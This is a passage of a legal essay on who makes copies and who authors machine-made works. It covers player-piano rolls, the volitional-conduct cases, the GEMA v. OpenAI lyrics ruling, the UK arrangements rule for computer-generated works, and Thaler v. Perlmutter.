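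Justice Holmes agreed with the result only because so many earlier decisions pointed that way. In his separate opinion, he described a musical composition as an arrangement of sounds, put into a tangible form from which it can be reproduced "either with or without continuous human intervention". He thought that, on principle, anything that mechanically reproduces the arrangement should count as a copy, and that Congress should change the statute if it was too narrow for that.

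Holmes had the stronger argument. The arranger in the roll factory deliberately copied Geibel's score, reading it and transferring it to paper note by note. The majority allowed this because the finished roll did not look like written music. The division of work also helped the defendants. The seller was not liable because a roll was not a copy, and playing the song at home infringed nothing. White-Smith had not complained of any public performance, and the Court expressly left open whether a company that sold rolls for public use might be contributing to someone else's infringement. This left a gap in liability that covered a million rolls a year.

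### Congress and Parliament decide who pays

Legislatures closed the gap within four years by naming a person to pay, without asking whose act the music was. In November 1908 the countries of the Berne Convention met in Berlin and reversed the rule of 1886. They gave composers the exclusive right to authorise the adaptation of their works to mechanical instruments and the public performance of those works on them, though each country could attach conditions.

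In March 1909, Congress passed a new Copyright Act that gave composers control over mechanical reproduction, subject to a compulsory licence. Once a copyright owner had used a song on rolls or records, or allowed someone else to, any other manufacturer could do the same by paying two cents for each roll or record it made. Congress was concerned about one company, Aeolian, whose competitors had come to hearings in 1906 in large numbers to warn that an ordinary exclusive right would give it a monopoly. Mostly IP History reports a general understanding that the compulsory licence was meant to prevent this. Historians disagree about whether Aeolian had paid composers before. Con Díaz writes that it customarily paid them nothing, while Mostly IP History reports that it continued a predecessor's practice of paying royalties. The new right covered only songs published after the Act took effect,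 so Apollo could go on selling "Kentucky Babe" without paying.

The manufacturer was a good choice to pay the two-cent royalty because it was easy to find, knew how many rolls it had made, and could pass the charge on to its customers. Charging the manufacturer also meant that nobody had to decide whether the person pedalling was performing the music or only powering the piano.

When the Royal Music Roll Company duplicated Aeolian's rolls, Aeolian sued under the new Act. Judge John Hazel, who had ruled against Aeolian's side at the White-Smith trial, held that paying for the licence to use a song did not entitle Royal to copy another company's work in arranging the song and punching the roll. The Mechanical Music Digest reprints his decision.

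Britain's Copyright Act 1911 also gave composers a right over rolls and records, subject to a compulsory licence. The royalty was at first two and a half percent of the retail price and later rose to five. Manufacturers paid it by buying adhesive labels from the copyright owner and sticking them on what they sold. In *Boosey and Company, Limited v. Goodson Gramophone Record Company, Limited* (1930), the Court of Appeal had to consider who should prove that the labels would not stick to the records.

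The 1911 Act went further than the American one by giving recordings their own copyright. The author of a recording was whoever owned the original plate when it was made, the same rule the Act applied to photographic negatives. If a soprano sang into a gramophone company's recording horn, the author was the company, not the soprano. The rule had little to do with authorship in the ordinary sense, but it meant that one Act settled both who owned a machine's output and who had to pay for the song in it.

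White-Smith's idea of a copy outlasted the player piano. As late as 1979, Con Díaz notes, a federal court in Illinois refused to protect object code, the zeros and ones that a computer runs, because it was not a "writing" or a "copy". By then Congress had passed the Copyright Act of 1976, which defines a copy as any object from which a work can be perceived, directly or with the help of a machine. Rolls, discs and computer memory all qualify.

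### Who pressed the button

The wider definition also made it harder to tell who had made a copy. Networked computers copy nearly everything that passes through them, usually with nobody watching. The United States imposes strict liability for copyright infringement, so ignorance is no defence. American judges therefore needed a way to decide which of these copies a computer's owner had made.

The leading case arose from a dispute over Scientology. Dennis Erlich, a former minister of the church, posted passages from its founder's writings to an online discussion group. He connected through a small bulletin board run by Thomas Klemesrud, which reached the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. Netcom's computers automatically stored his posts for eleven days and passed them on to other servers. The copyright owners asked Netcom to cut him off and sued when it refused.

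In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), Judge Ronald Whyte held that Netcom had not itself copied anything. He wrote that even strict liability should require "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when someone else uses the defendant's system to make a copy. He compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it. He reasoned that if Netcom were directly liable, every server that relayed the posts around the world would be too. But he left open whether Netcom was liable for contributing to Erlich's infringement after learning of it.

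"Volition" is a slightly misleading word here, because Netcom freely chose to install its computers and leave them running, though it did not choose to copy these passages. Under the volitional-conduct test, an act belongs to the person whose choice set off that particular act of the machine. In this case that person was Erlich. There is no direct infringer if nobody made such a choice.

The test was harder to apply in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually known as *Cablevision*. The cable company Cablevision planned to replace the video recorders in its subscribers' homes with hard drives in its own buildings. When a subscriber pressed "record" on a remote control, the hard drives would store a separate copy for that subscriber. A federal appeals court in New York held that the subscriber, not Cablevision, made the copy. The court saw a significant difference between asking a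 human employee, who then chooses to operate the copying machine, and giving a command to a system that automatically obeys.

Cablevision had more control than the owner of a photocopier, since it decided which channels subscribers could record. The judges thought this was not enough, because Cablevision did not decide which programmes those channels showed. They had some reservations about the result, and left open whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it should be directly liable even though somebody else made it.

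The distinction between an employee and a machine gives companies an odd incentive to automate. If a copy shop's clerk photocopies a textbook at a student's request, the shop is liable for the copies. If the shop replaces the clerk with a machine that does the same job at the student's command, the student is the one who made them. The textbook is copied either way, but its author now has to sue the student instead of the shop, and a student is rarely worth suing.

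Aereo built its business on the *Cablevision* decision. It kept thousands of small antennas and assigned one to each subscriber who asked to watch a television programme. Its computers then made a separate copy for that subscriber and streamed it a few seconds behind the broadcast. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Aereo itself was performing the programmes publicly. Justice Breyer pointed out that Congress had amended the law in 1976 to reach cable companies that retransmitted broadcasts. He reasoned that Aereo was doing much the same thing, and that the subscriber's click did not make a critical difference.

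Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have applied the volitional-conduct test. He reasoned that a company offering films on demand also responds automatically to its customers, but it performs the films because it chooses them. Aereo did not choose the programs its customers watched, and he compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. Yet Scalia shared the majority's feeling that Aereo's conduct should not be allowed, and suggested that the broadcasters might win on other legal grounds. The majority did not reject the test, and lower courts have continued to use it. They have had less guidance on when a service is so similar to an old cable company that the test does not apply.

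One of those other routes is contributory liability, which holds a person responsible for someone else's infringement. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2026 in a case about the internet provider Cox, which Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists among its picks for the first half of the year. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict because Cox kept serving subscribers it knew were sharing songs illegally. An appeals court threw out the damages but upheld Cox's contributory liability. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe, as shown by encouraging them to do so or designing the service for that purpose, and that continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough.

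This upsets the compromise in *Netcom*. Judge Whyte could accept that the company had copied nothing because the copyright owner could still sue it for contributory infringement if it ignored complaints. After *Cox*, that claim will usually fail too, leaving the owner with a claim only against the user who initiated the copying.

### Lyrics on request

A chatbot also responds automatically to its users, so its operator can try the same defence. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) rejected it in November 2025 in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". Its evidence was ChatGPT's answers to simple questions. GEMA's lawyers asked for the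 text of a song, then the chorus, then the first and second verses, and ChatGPT produced the lyrics with some changes.

OpenAI argued that the user who enters a prompt makes the output. The court held the operator responsible because it has *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. German lawyers know the term mainly from criminal law, where it separates the person who commits a crime from those who merely help. A user can take over this control by provoking an output, but not by asking a simple question. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons in English: OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained its models on them and was responsible for the models' architecture and for what they memorised, and the models generated the specific content of the answers.

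This is persuasive because GEMA's lawyers supplied only a title, and the rest of the song came from the model. A person who photocopies a book, by contrast, has to bring the book, just as Erlich supplied the passages that Netcom's computers stored. An American judge who followed Scalia's reasoning in *Aereo* might reach the same result, on the ground that OpenAI had chosen the content. OpenAI would presumably answer that it gathered text in enormous quantities and did not choose these nine songs the way a film service chooses a film.

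The one weak spot in GEMA's evidence is that, for some tests, the lawyers set up custom versions of the chatbot with an instruction that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. This instruction comes closer to provoking the output than the questions do. But the lawyers had switched off web search in these versions, and no instruction can make a model recite a song it has not memorised.

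The volitional-conduct test has more trouble with the element of chance in a chatbot's answers. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. The same question can therefore produce the correct verse one time and a garbled one the next, without the user or the company having chosen either. GEMA argued that OpenAI had chosen to build in this randomness and could remove it at any time. That is a good answer if responsibility goes to whoever controls the system, but a weaker one if somebody must have chosen the particular copy.

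The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' case-tracker page, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Munich judges also mentioned a Hungarian case that was then before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Audiovisual Observatory identifies it as C-250/25. The Hungarian court had asked, among other things, whether a chatbot's provider reproduces a newspaper article when the chatbot displays it in response to a user's instruction.

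The Munich Regional Court has applied a similar approach to music. Rath (2026) reported in July, in *Klage der Gema*, that the court had ordered the AI music company Suno to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), GEMA submitted six sample compositions, and the songs the system generated were one of four separate infringements by the company.

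### A machine that nobody asked

In all the American cases so far, somebody had posted something or pressed a button. A recorder made by the satellite company Dish reduced that human role. Once a customer switched on a feature called PrimeTime Anytime, the recorder saved the four big networks' whole evening schedule, night after night. Dish decided when the recordings started and ended. A customer who enabled the feature in January had hardly chosen a particular comedy recorded in May, but a federal appeals court held in 2013 that the customer made the copies.

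Google's crawler copies web pages for its search engine without any user requesting them. In *Field v. Google* (2006), Field, a writer, complained that people could open stored copies of his pages through a link in the search results. The court held that the users who clicked the link had set off the copying he complained about. He did not complain about the copies the crawler had made earlier, so the court did not have to decide whose act those were. It would have been strange to attribute them to nobody, since Google had built the crawler to copy pages.

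Suppose a hotel installs a self-playing piano in its bar. The piano's software monitors radio broadcasts and adds songs that seem to keep guests ordering drinks to its repertoire. One night it records and stores a new song. No guest has asked for the song, and the manager has never heard it. The developer, in another country, wrote the instruction to copy popular music but did not choose any particular song.

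If the test for direct infringement requires that someone chose this particular copy, no one meets it. The song's owner cannot sue for contributory infringement either, because that claim requires a direct infringer. She is in the same position as Geibel's publisher in 1908, even though nobody now doubts that the piano's memory contains a copy.

A court could avoid this by requiring a less specific choice. Judge Whyte wrote of volition "or causation", and in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) a federal appeals court treated the requirement as a matter of proximate cause. The hotel decided to run a machine meant to collect songs, whereas Netcom decided to carry whatever its customers sent. On this reading the hotel made the copy, at least if it knew how the piano worked. If it did not, the developer is the better candidate, because it chose to have the piano copy songs unasked.

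This case would be easier to decide under the Munich court's approach, which starts with the operator and moves responsibility to the user only if the user provokes the output. Without a user, the operator remains responsible. A court may still have to decide whether the operator is the hotel or a developer that runs the software from its own servers, but it does not have to find anyone who wanted that song.

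## The person who made the necessary arrangements: statutes on computer-generated works

Since 1988, British copyright law has had a separate rule for computer-generated works that no human wrote, drew or composed. The author of such a work is whoever undertook the arrangements necessary for its creation. Under this arrangements test, a claimant does not need to have conceived the work, as Sarony did, or to have triggered the particular machine operation that produced it. A shopkeeper who pointed a security camera at her door and left for the night would have a good claim to be the author of an image it took of a burglar, provided that a court accepted the camera as a computer.

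### The computer as a tool

In the decade before 1988, official committees in Britain and the United States thought that ordinary copyright law could deal with computers. The British committee, chaired by the copyright judge Mr Justice Whitford, reviewed the whole of copyright law and published its report on 3 March 1977 (Hansard 1977). The committee regarded the computer as a tool, like a slide rule or a paintbrush. It considered the author of the output to be whoever had devised the instructions and originated the data, often several people jointly.

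The U.S. Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) to study computers and photocopying. Its 1978 final report compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an inert instrument that does only what somebody directs it to do. CONTU concluded that the author was the person who used the computer.

The committees agreed that the computer was a tool but disagreed about whose tool it was. A paintbrush doesn't raise this question, because nobody regards its maker as the painter. But a computer needs people to write the program, supply the data and run it, and they may never have met.

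Whitford applied his committee's view in 1985, in *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post*, one of the cases in CIPIL's *Virtual Museum*, a Cambridge collection of images from copyright disputes. The Express newspapers were running a prize game in which readers checked the letters on a card against grids printed in the paper. The Liverpool paper reprinted the grids and argued that they had no author because a computer had produced them. Whitford replied that this was like saying a pen is the author of a book. He found that the author of the grids was a Mr Ertel, who had written the programs.

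The comparison with a pen was good enough for that case, because Ertel had designed the grids for the Express and nobody else claimed them. But a writer with a pen chooses every letter, while Ertel wrote rules and let the computer produce letter sequences that satisfied them.

In a 1986 article, Samuelson considered five possible authors for a program's output and recommended that the user should generally own it. She accepted that a user might contribute very little, but the user brings the work into existence and is best placed to publish it. The program's developer has already been paid for the program and would have trouble finding out what others had made with it. These reasons for granting a property right would hold even if the user had created nothing in the ordinary sense.

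### What Parliament enacted

British ministers at first saw no need for a special rule. *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (Goold, 2021) describes a 1986 white paper that identified three possible authors: the person who wrote the program, the person who originated the data and the person responsible for running the computer. The white paper found that the lack of a specific rule caused no practical problems. Courts could look for whoever had supplied the "essential skill and labour", and if nobody had, there was no work worth protecting.

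Parliament nevertheless enacted a special rule two years later. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Lord Young, then trade secretary, who told Parliament that this was "the first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted people to be able to invest in such systems with confidence. The government also had more ordinary outputs in mind, such as weather maps, statistical data and the results of expert systems (programs that applied a specialist's rules to a problem). A computer might draw a weather map from thousands of readings without anyone deciding where the lines went.

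The peers who debated authorship also discussed an older machine, the camera. Hansard (1987) records that Lord Kilbracken, himself a photographer, wanted the bill to state that the author of a photograph is the photographer, but the Act contains no such statement.

Section 178 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* defines computer-generated works as those "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) provides that the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work".

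A court must first look for a human author under the ordinary rules, and it asks who made the necessary arrangements only if it finds none. A novelist who uses an AI system to tidy up her commas is therefore the author of the novel, however much someone else did to arrange for the software. If there is no human author and nobody made the necessary arrangements, the work has no author and no copyright.

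An early version of the definition referred to "a computer". According to Hansard (1988), Lord Young had the "a" removed because it should not matter whether one computer or several had generated the work. The same change was made to a parallel rule on designs. Because of this wording, nobody has to establish which machine made a picture when it comes from one of today's image models, which run on many machines at once.

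A company can make the necessary arrangements, so it can be the author of a computer-generated work. Copyright in such a work lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made. If a poet writes a sonnet at 30 and dies at 80, the sonnet is protected under the ordinary term for about 120 years, more than twice as long as a computer-generated sonnet made on the same day would be.

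The author of a computer-generated work also lacks the two main moral rights, to be named as the author and to object to a distorted version of the work. In the debate recorded in Hansard as *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill HL*, the minister Lord Beaverbrook explained that moral rights protect the personal side of creative work, and that the person who arranges for a computer to generate something "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort". Parliament therefore gave the person it called the author roughly the position of an owner, who can sue somebody who copies the work but cannot insist on a credit.

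### Who arranges a film

The Act does not define "arrangements". The word came from the law on films, which since the Copyright Act 1956 had defined a film's maker as the person who made the necessary arrangements. A film needs a script, a camera crew, actors, permits and a lot of money, and lawmakers wanted one person, usually the producer, to be able to own the result.

Nobody thought the producer was the artist. In the debate in which Lord Beaverbrook spoke, Lord Graham of Edmonton asked whether producers should be free to make unjustified changes to a director's work "merely because they undertake the arrangements for the film". Lord Lloyd of Hampstead agreed that directors needed protection because they made a major creative contribution. British law has since made the principal director a joint author of the film with the producer, but it still defines the producer as the person who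 makes the necessary arrangements.

Judges have looked mainly at who started the project, who organised it and who paid. In *Century Communications v Mayfair Entertainment* (1993), about a film shot in China, the court chose the company that had done all three. In *Slater v Wimmer* (2012), a skydiver and his cameraman disputed the ownership of footage of a jump near Mount Everest. The judge held that the skydiver, who had paid for the filming, was the producer and the cameraman was the director, so they owned the film jointly.

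Under this approach, the owners of the London Stereoscopic Company would have had a much better case than they did in *Nottage v Jackson*, where arranging and paying for the cricket photograph did not make them its authors.

A film producer's arrangements are expensive, take months and concern one particular film. A person who generates a picture may spend only a few seconds on it, using a system that somebody else spent years building for general use. The word "arrangements" covers both kinds of effort, but the comparison with films is weak because the film cases do not show how to weigh one kind against the other.

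### The programmer and the player

The leading decision on section 9(3), *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors*, concerned a coin-operated pool game in pubs and arcades. Kitchin (2006) had to decide who authored the pictures shown on screen during play.

Nova's pool game, Pocket Money, paid cash prizes to skilful players. David Jones, a Nova director, drew the table, balls and cue with Photoshop and stored them in the computer's memory, with the cue in many different positions. He also wrote the program that combined these images into frames. The player turned a knob to swing the cue around the white ball, then pressed a button to take the shot, and the timing of the press determined the shot's power. Nova claimed that two rival games infringed its copyright.

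Jones was clearly the author of the images he had drawn, because he had used a mouse much as he might have used a brush. Authorship of the frames was harder to decide, because each depended on where the balls had rolled and what the player did next, and Jones had never seen most of them. Kitchin held that either Jones or his program had created the frames. To the extent that a frame was computer-generated, Kitchin held that Jones was still its author, because he had designed the elements of the game, devised the rules and logic that produced each frame, and written the program.

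The player was not an author. Kitchin wrote that "all he has done is to play the game", without contributing any artistic skill or labour or undertaking any of the arrangements.

Nova still lost, because its rivals had copied only general ideas for a pool game. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on that ground.

The decision is weaker support for programmers than it first appears. Kitchin did not need to decide whether the frames had a human author, because Jones was the author in either case. He also did not have to choose between Jones and someone who had run the program to make pictures for his own purposes, because the player wanted to win money and the pictures appeared as a result of his playing.

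Kitchin gave the player's lack of artistic skill and his failure to undertake any arrangements as two separate reasons. The judgment therefore does not quite support Goold, who thinks the court treated undertaking the arrangements as the same thing as contributing artistic skill.

### An image from a commercial model

Most people who generate pictures today use a model that one company built and another may have put on a website. Suppose a card company lets customers design birthday cards online. It rents an image model from a developer, instructs the model to make every picture look like a watercolour, and charges for each card. A customer asks for a hedgehog conducting an orchestra of snails, and another firm later prints the resulting picture on mugs without permission. If a court decides that the picture has no human author, the developer, the card company and the customer can each claim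 to have made the necessary arrangements.

The developer will rely on *Nova*. Like Jones, it wrote the software and devised the logic that produces each picture, and the hedgehog picture would not exist without its work. But Jones had drawn the balls and the cue and planned a game in which they would appear, while the developer had not planned a picture of a hedgehog. Section 9(3) concerns the arrangements for the creation of "the work", and the developer made the same arrangements for this picture as for millions of others.

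The card company, as the deployer, most resembles a film producer because it organised the service, paid for the computing and chose the watercolour style. But it did not start this picture and knew nothing about it until the order came in.

The customer started the process, chose the subject and paid for the card. For general-purpose systems, the UK Government says that the author will "usually" be the person who entered the prompt, which favours the customer. Samuelson's argument for the user also supports him. But it seems generous to describe typing one sentence as undertaking arrangements, and the card company can compare him to the player in *Nova*. That comparison is fairly weak, because the player turned a knob to move a cue that Jones had already drawn, whereas the customer's request is the only reason the picture contains a hedgehog.

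The customer probably has the best claim. The card company's claim would be stronger if the company offered only a menu of twelve animals and wrote the full prompts itself. Its claim would be stronger still if the company set its system to read the news every morning and generate a topical card without any customer asking, because then nobody else would have arranged for that particular card.

A court might also treat the customer and the card company as joint authors. Neither could then license the hedgehog without the other's consent, which is burdensome for a £4 card, even if joint authorship sounds fair.

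Contracts can avoid much of this argument. If the developer and the card company both transfer whatever rights they have to the customer, he owns the picture whoever its author was. OpenAI told the British government that it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs". The length of protection also does not depend on who the author was, since the 50 years run from when the picture was made, not from anyone's death.

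The three claims look different when the user does more of the work. Goold's example is *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, which Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500. A French collective called Obvious had fed 30,000 portraits to a machine-learning algorithm, which Goold credits to a coder named Robbie Barrat. Obvious chose a frame and signed the picture with a line of code. If section 9(3) had applied, Obvious would have had a strong claim to be the author ahead of Barrat, because it had the idea, gathered the portraits and ran the algorithm to produce pictures of this kind.

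SCL's *Can Copyright Survive Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) raises a different difficulty. Section 9(3) assumes that somebody always made the arrangements, which was safe in 1988 but may not remain so as AI systems do more on their own. In practice there will nearly always be a person who installed the system, pays for it and could turn it off. The more likely problem is that this person's arrangements are remote from the work. If a company tells an AI agent to increase its sales, and the agent decides to commission a jingle from a second agent, the company has certainly made some arrangements, but it is less clear that it arranged for the creation of the jingle.

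### Original, but without an author

A more basic objection is that section 9(3) may never apply to anything. The Act protects literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works only if they are original. The Court of Appeal explained this requirement in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), a dispute between former business partners over options-trading software. London Freelance Branch's *How ‘original’ does your work have to be to be protected* quotes the test, which requires authors to make "free and creative choices" that stamp the work with their personal touch.

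If somebody made such choices, the work has a human author and is not computer-generated. Without such choices, it is not original and has no copyright. Section 9(3) seems to have no effect in either case.

Goold made this argument two years before *THJ*. He thinks the contradiction has existed since 1988, because the older British test of skill, labour and judgement also assumed a human being. He considers several ways to resolve the contradiction and rejects them all.

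One approach is to treat a computer-generated work as original if the computer did not copy it. A judge came close to this meaning in 1916. But the Act requires that sound recordings and films not be copied, without requiring them to be original, so "original" presumably means something other than "not copied". Goold compares lawyers who redefine "original" in this way to Humpty Dumpty, who claimed that words meant whatever he chose.

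The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz resolves the problem another way, by treating section 9(3) as an exception to the originality requirement. Goold replies that if that were so, Parliament would have added computer-generated works to the Act's list of protected works, next to films and sound recordings. Parliament did not do this, and section 9(3) refers to the ordinary literary and artistic works that must be original.

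The UK Government acknowledges the contradiction but doubts that a court would find section 9(3) meaningless, because Parliament clearly intended it to have some effect. This prediction is sensible, but it leaves open which works courts should protect.

The parliamentary history gives the exception more support than Goold allows. He cites the 1986 white paper, which would have refused protection where nobody had used any skill, as evidence that computer-generated works must be original. But the white paper also advised against a special rule, and Parliament then made one. Lord Beaverbrook told the Lords that the person making the arrangements would have made no creative effort, so he can hardly have expected that person to supply the originality. British courts have been willing since 1992 to consult clear statements by ministers when a statute is ambiguous, and Beaverbrook's statement is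 fairly clear.

To give effect to both parts of the Act, a court could ask whether the work would be original if a human had made it. The hedgehog would pass this test, but a plain blue square or a single word would not. Goold would probably object, with some justification, that this is another redefinition. But the section already treats someone who is not the author as the author, so the test would at least be consistent with it.

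### The same rule in other countries

A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI generated content in the UK* describes the UK as "one of the few countries" with specific rules on computer-generated works. Ireland, New Zealand, Hong Kong and South Africa use almost the same words as the British provision, India uses a variation on them, and Ukraine has created a separate right. Press reports sometimes wrongly describe the British provision as the only one of its kind.

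| Country | Year | Who gets the right | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1988 | Whoever undertook the necessary arrangements | 50 years from creation |
| South Africa | 1992 | Whoever undertook the necessary arrangements | No special term |
| India | 1994 | Whoever "causes the work to be created" | No special term |
| New Zealand | 1994 | Whoever undertook the necessary arrangements | 50 years from creation |
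| Hong Kong | 1997 | Whoever undertook the necessary arrangements | 50 years from creation |
| Ireland | 2000 | Whoever undertook the necessary arrangements | 70 years from lawful publication |
| Ukraine | 2023 | Holders of rights in the program, or its licensed users | 25 years from creation |

The UK Government also lists Singapore, but its inclusion is doubtful. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2011 that works of this kind need a human author, and the country's copyright statute has no equivalent of section 9(3).

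India's wording could lead to different results. Everyone in the birthday-card example caused the hedgehog picture in the sense that it would not exist without them, so an Indian court would have to choose among them. It might ask who most nearly caused the picture, much as Brett did in *Nottage*. That test would probably favour the customer, who asked for the picture, over a company that had only organised and paid for the service. A court applying the British wording would find it harder to dismiss organisation and payment.

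The lack of a special term in India and South Africa can also make protection oddly long. Copyright in a literary work there normally lasts until a set number of years after the author's death. If the person who caused a computer to write a poem was 20 at the time, the poem might be protected for more than a century.

Ukraine avoided the conflict with originality by protecting "non-original objects" that a computer program generates without a person directly taking part in forming them. An object must differ from existing similar ones, which is closer to patent law's novelty requirement than to originality. The right is separate from copyright and includes no moral rights. If a person creates a work with a computer's help, ordinary copyright applies.

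This is roughly the kind of right that Goold says the British Parliament could have created but did not. It is more coherent than section 9(3), but it does not settle who owns the hedgehog. The developer owns the program and the customer may have a licence to use it, so both fit the description. The Ukrainian rule depends on rights in the program, which a contract can prove, while the British rule depends on who did what. When several people hold such rights, they still have to settle by contract which of them owns the output.

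### The proposal to abolish the British rule

In its March 2026 report, the British government proposes to keep monitoring how people use the protection in section 9(3) and to abolish it unless there is evidence that it is still valuable. Works that people make with the help of AI would keep their ordinary copyright.

The government's main reason is that the original case for the rule has weakened. In the 1980s, computer-generated works could be difficult and expensive to produce, and investors might have needed assurance that competitors would not copy them. AI systems now produce text and pictures in huge quantities at very little cost. The database right that Britain adopted in the 1990s probably protects collections of weather data, one of the original examples. The United States and China have no such rule, and both attract more AI investment than Britain.

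Goold had made a similar economic argument. Copyright restricts what everyone else can do with a work, so it needs a justification, and he sees no sign that people would stop generating pictures if copyright didn't protect them. The database right requires a substantial investment, but section 9(3) would protect a picture that took four seconds to generate and cost a fraction of a penny.

The government had consulted on the question between December 2024 and February 2025, as part of a wider consultation on copyright and AI that drew 11,520 responses. Fewer than half of respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works. Among those who answered in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the current protection. On a separate question, 87% of those who answered thought the law would benefit from being clearer.

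These percentages don't measure public opinion, because most responses to the consultation reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters. It is more telling that almost nobody defended the rule. Few AI companies said much about it, and some said that removing it would not affect them.

Some respondents did expect removal to hurt them. Only 34% answered the survey's question about the effect on their own organisation, but 41% of those who did expected a minor or significant negative effect. The most common explanation was that removal would cause confusion. That might be true for a business that is unsure whether its staff do enough to count as authors of the pictures they generate. Section 9(3) gives such a business a kind of insurance, since somebody will own the picture even if the staff turn out not to be its authors.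 The business can benefit from this protection without going to court, so the lack of court cases does not prove that the rule has no value. Still, the government found only minimal evidence that anyone uses it, and much of what respondents said about its economic effects was speculation.

Removal would not spare human artists from competing with AI outputs, as some of its supporters argued it would. The card company could go on selling its hedgehog cards without copyright, and so could anyone who copied them. The price might even fall, which would make things harder for an illustrator who draws hedgehogs by hand.

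Other respondents wanted to reform the rule. They suggested protecting computer-generated works as the law protects sound recordings and broadcasts, or cutting the term to between two and ten years. Either would be easier to justify for a picture that took four seconds to make. In the open answers, respondents often proposed that artists whose work had trained a model should share in the rights or the money, which would add a fourth and very large group of claimants.

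The government prefers repeal, but this requires legislation, and the report sets no date for it. Hong Kong's government, by contrast, proposed in a 2024 consultation to keep its version of the rule.

Repealing the provision on computer-generated works would not remove the arrangements test from British law. The government says that AI-generated music and video could still be protected as sound recordings and films, which do not have to be original. The owner is the producer, defined as the person who undertook the necessary arrangements. Someone who had an AI system write and perform a song might therefore own the recording but not the tune, so others could sing it if they made their own recording.

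## Control over the expression, and outputs that have no author

If Parliament abolishes section 9(3), nobody in Britain will own copyright in a picture that has no human author. This is already the position in the United States, where the Copyright Office and the courts apply the control-over-expression test. Under this test, a person is the author only of the elements whose form he or she determined, and the other elements have no author.

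A judge who looks for the effective cause, as Brett did, attributes the whole picture to one person, while the control test lets a judge divide it. Suppose the customer who ordered a picture of a hedgehog conducting an orchestra of snails draws an elaborate bow tie on the hedgehog in pen. He is the author of the bow tie. The firm that prints mugs needs his permission to copy the bow tie, but it can copy the hedgehog and the snails without anyone's permission.

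The test builds on an old distinction between ideas and expression. Anyone may paint a hedgehog with a baton, because copyright protects the particular form someone gives an idea, not the idea itself. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that copyright covers only the parts of a work that are original to the author, and that hard work alone is not enough for protection.

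### A machine named as the author

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied in 2019 to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by his software, the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote on the form that the picture was "Created autonomously by machine". When the Copyright Office refused, he agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship but argued that the law should not require it.

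In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Millett worked out the meaning from what the Act assumes about authors. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, and so must be able to own property. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. Transferring a copyright requires a signature. The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and it defines a joint work by what its authors intended. A machine has no family, nationality or intentions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as equipment that has an owner and may need repair.

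Millett did not make any of these attributes a condition of authorship. In the nineteenth century, for example, married women wrote copyrighted books, although the law did not let them own the copyright. Millett argued that the provisions, read together, make sense only if authors are human.

Thaler replied that companies already count as authors of works made for hire. Millett answered that under the Act an employer is only "considered" the author, and that a human being must still create the work. Thaler's argument that the Creativity Machine was his employee failed for the same reason.

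Millett also relied on history. The Copyright Office adopted a rule requiring human authors in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act, and CONTU took the same view. CONTU's comparison of a computer to a typewriter fits the Creativity Machine poorly, but Millett needed it only as evidence of what "author" meant in 1976.

Thaler argued on policy grounds that the rule would discourage creative work. Millett pointed out that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people who use AI can still claim copyright in what they make with it. She left the question of machines as intelligent as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, for Congress to address when it arises.

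On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

### What the ruling left open

Thaler told the trial judge, for the first time, that he had instructed and directed the machine himself. This was a much better argument than the one he had made to the Copyright Office, but the appeals court refused to consider it because he had raised it too late. The case therefore establishes that a machine cannot be an author but leaves open whether Thaler could have been one.

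Millett wrote that the human author could be whoever "created, operated, or used" the AI. That phrase covers the developer, the deployer and the user, and she had no reason to choose among them. She also declined to say how much an AI system may contribute to a work before the person stops being its author. She did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, so Congress may still be free to protect machine-made works.

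Most people who want copyright in a picture will name themselves as the author on the application, so few will repeat Thaler's possible mistake of naming the machine.

### What a prompt determines

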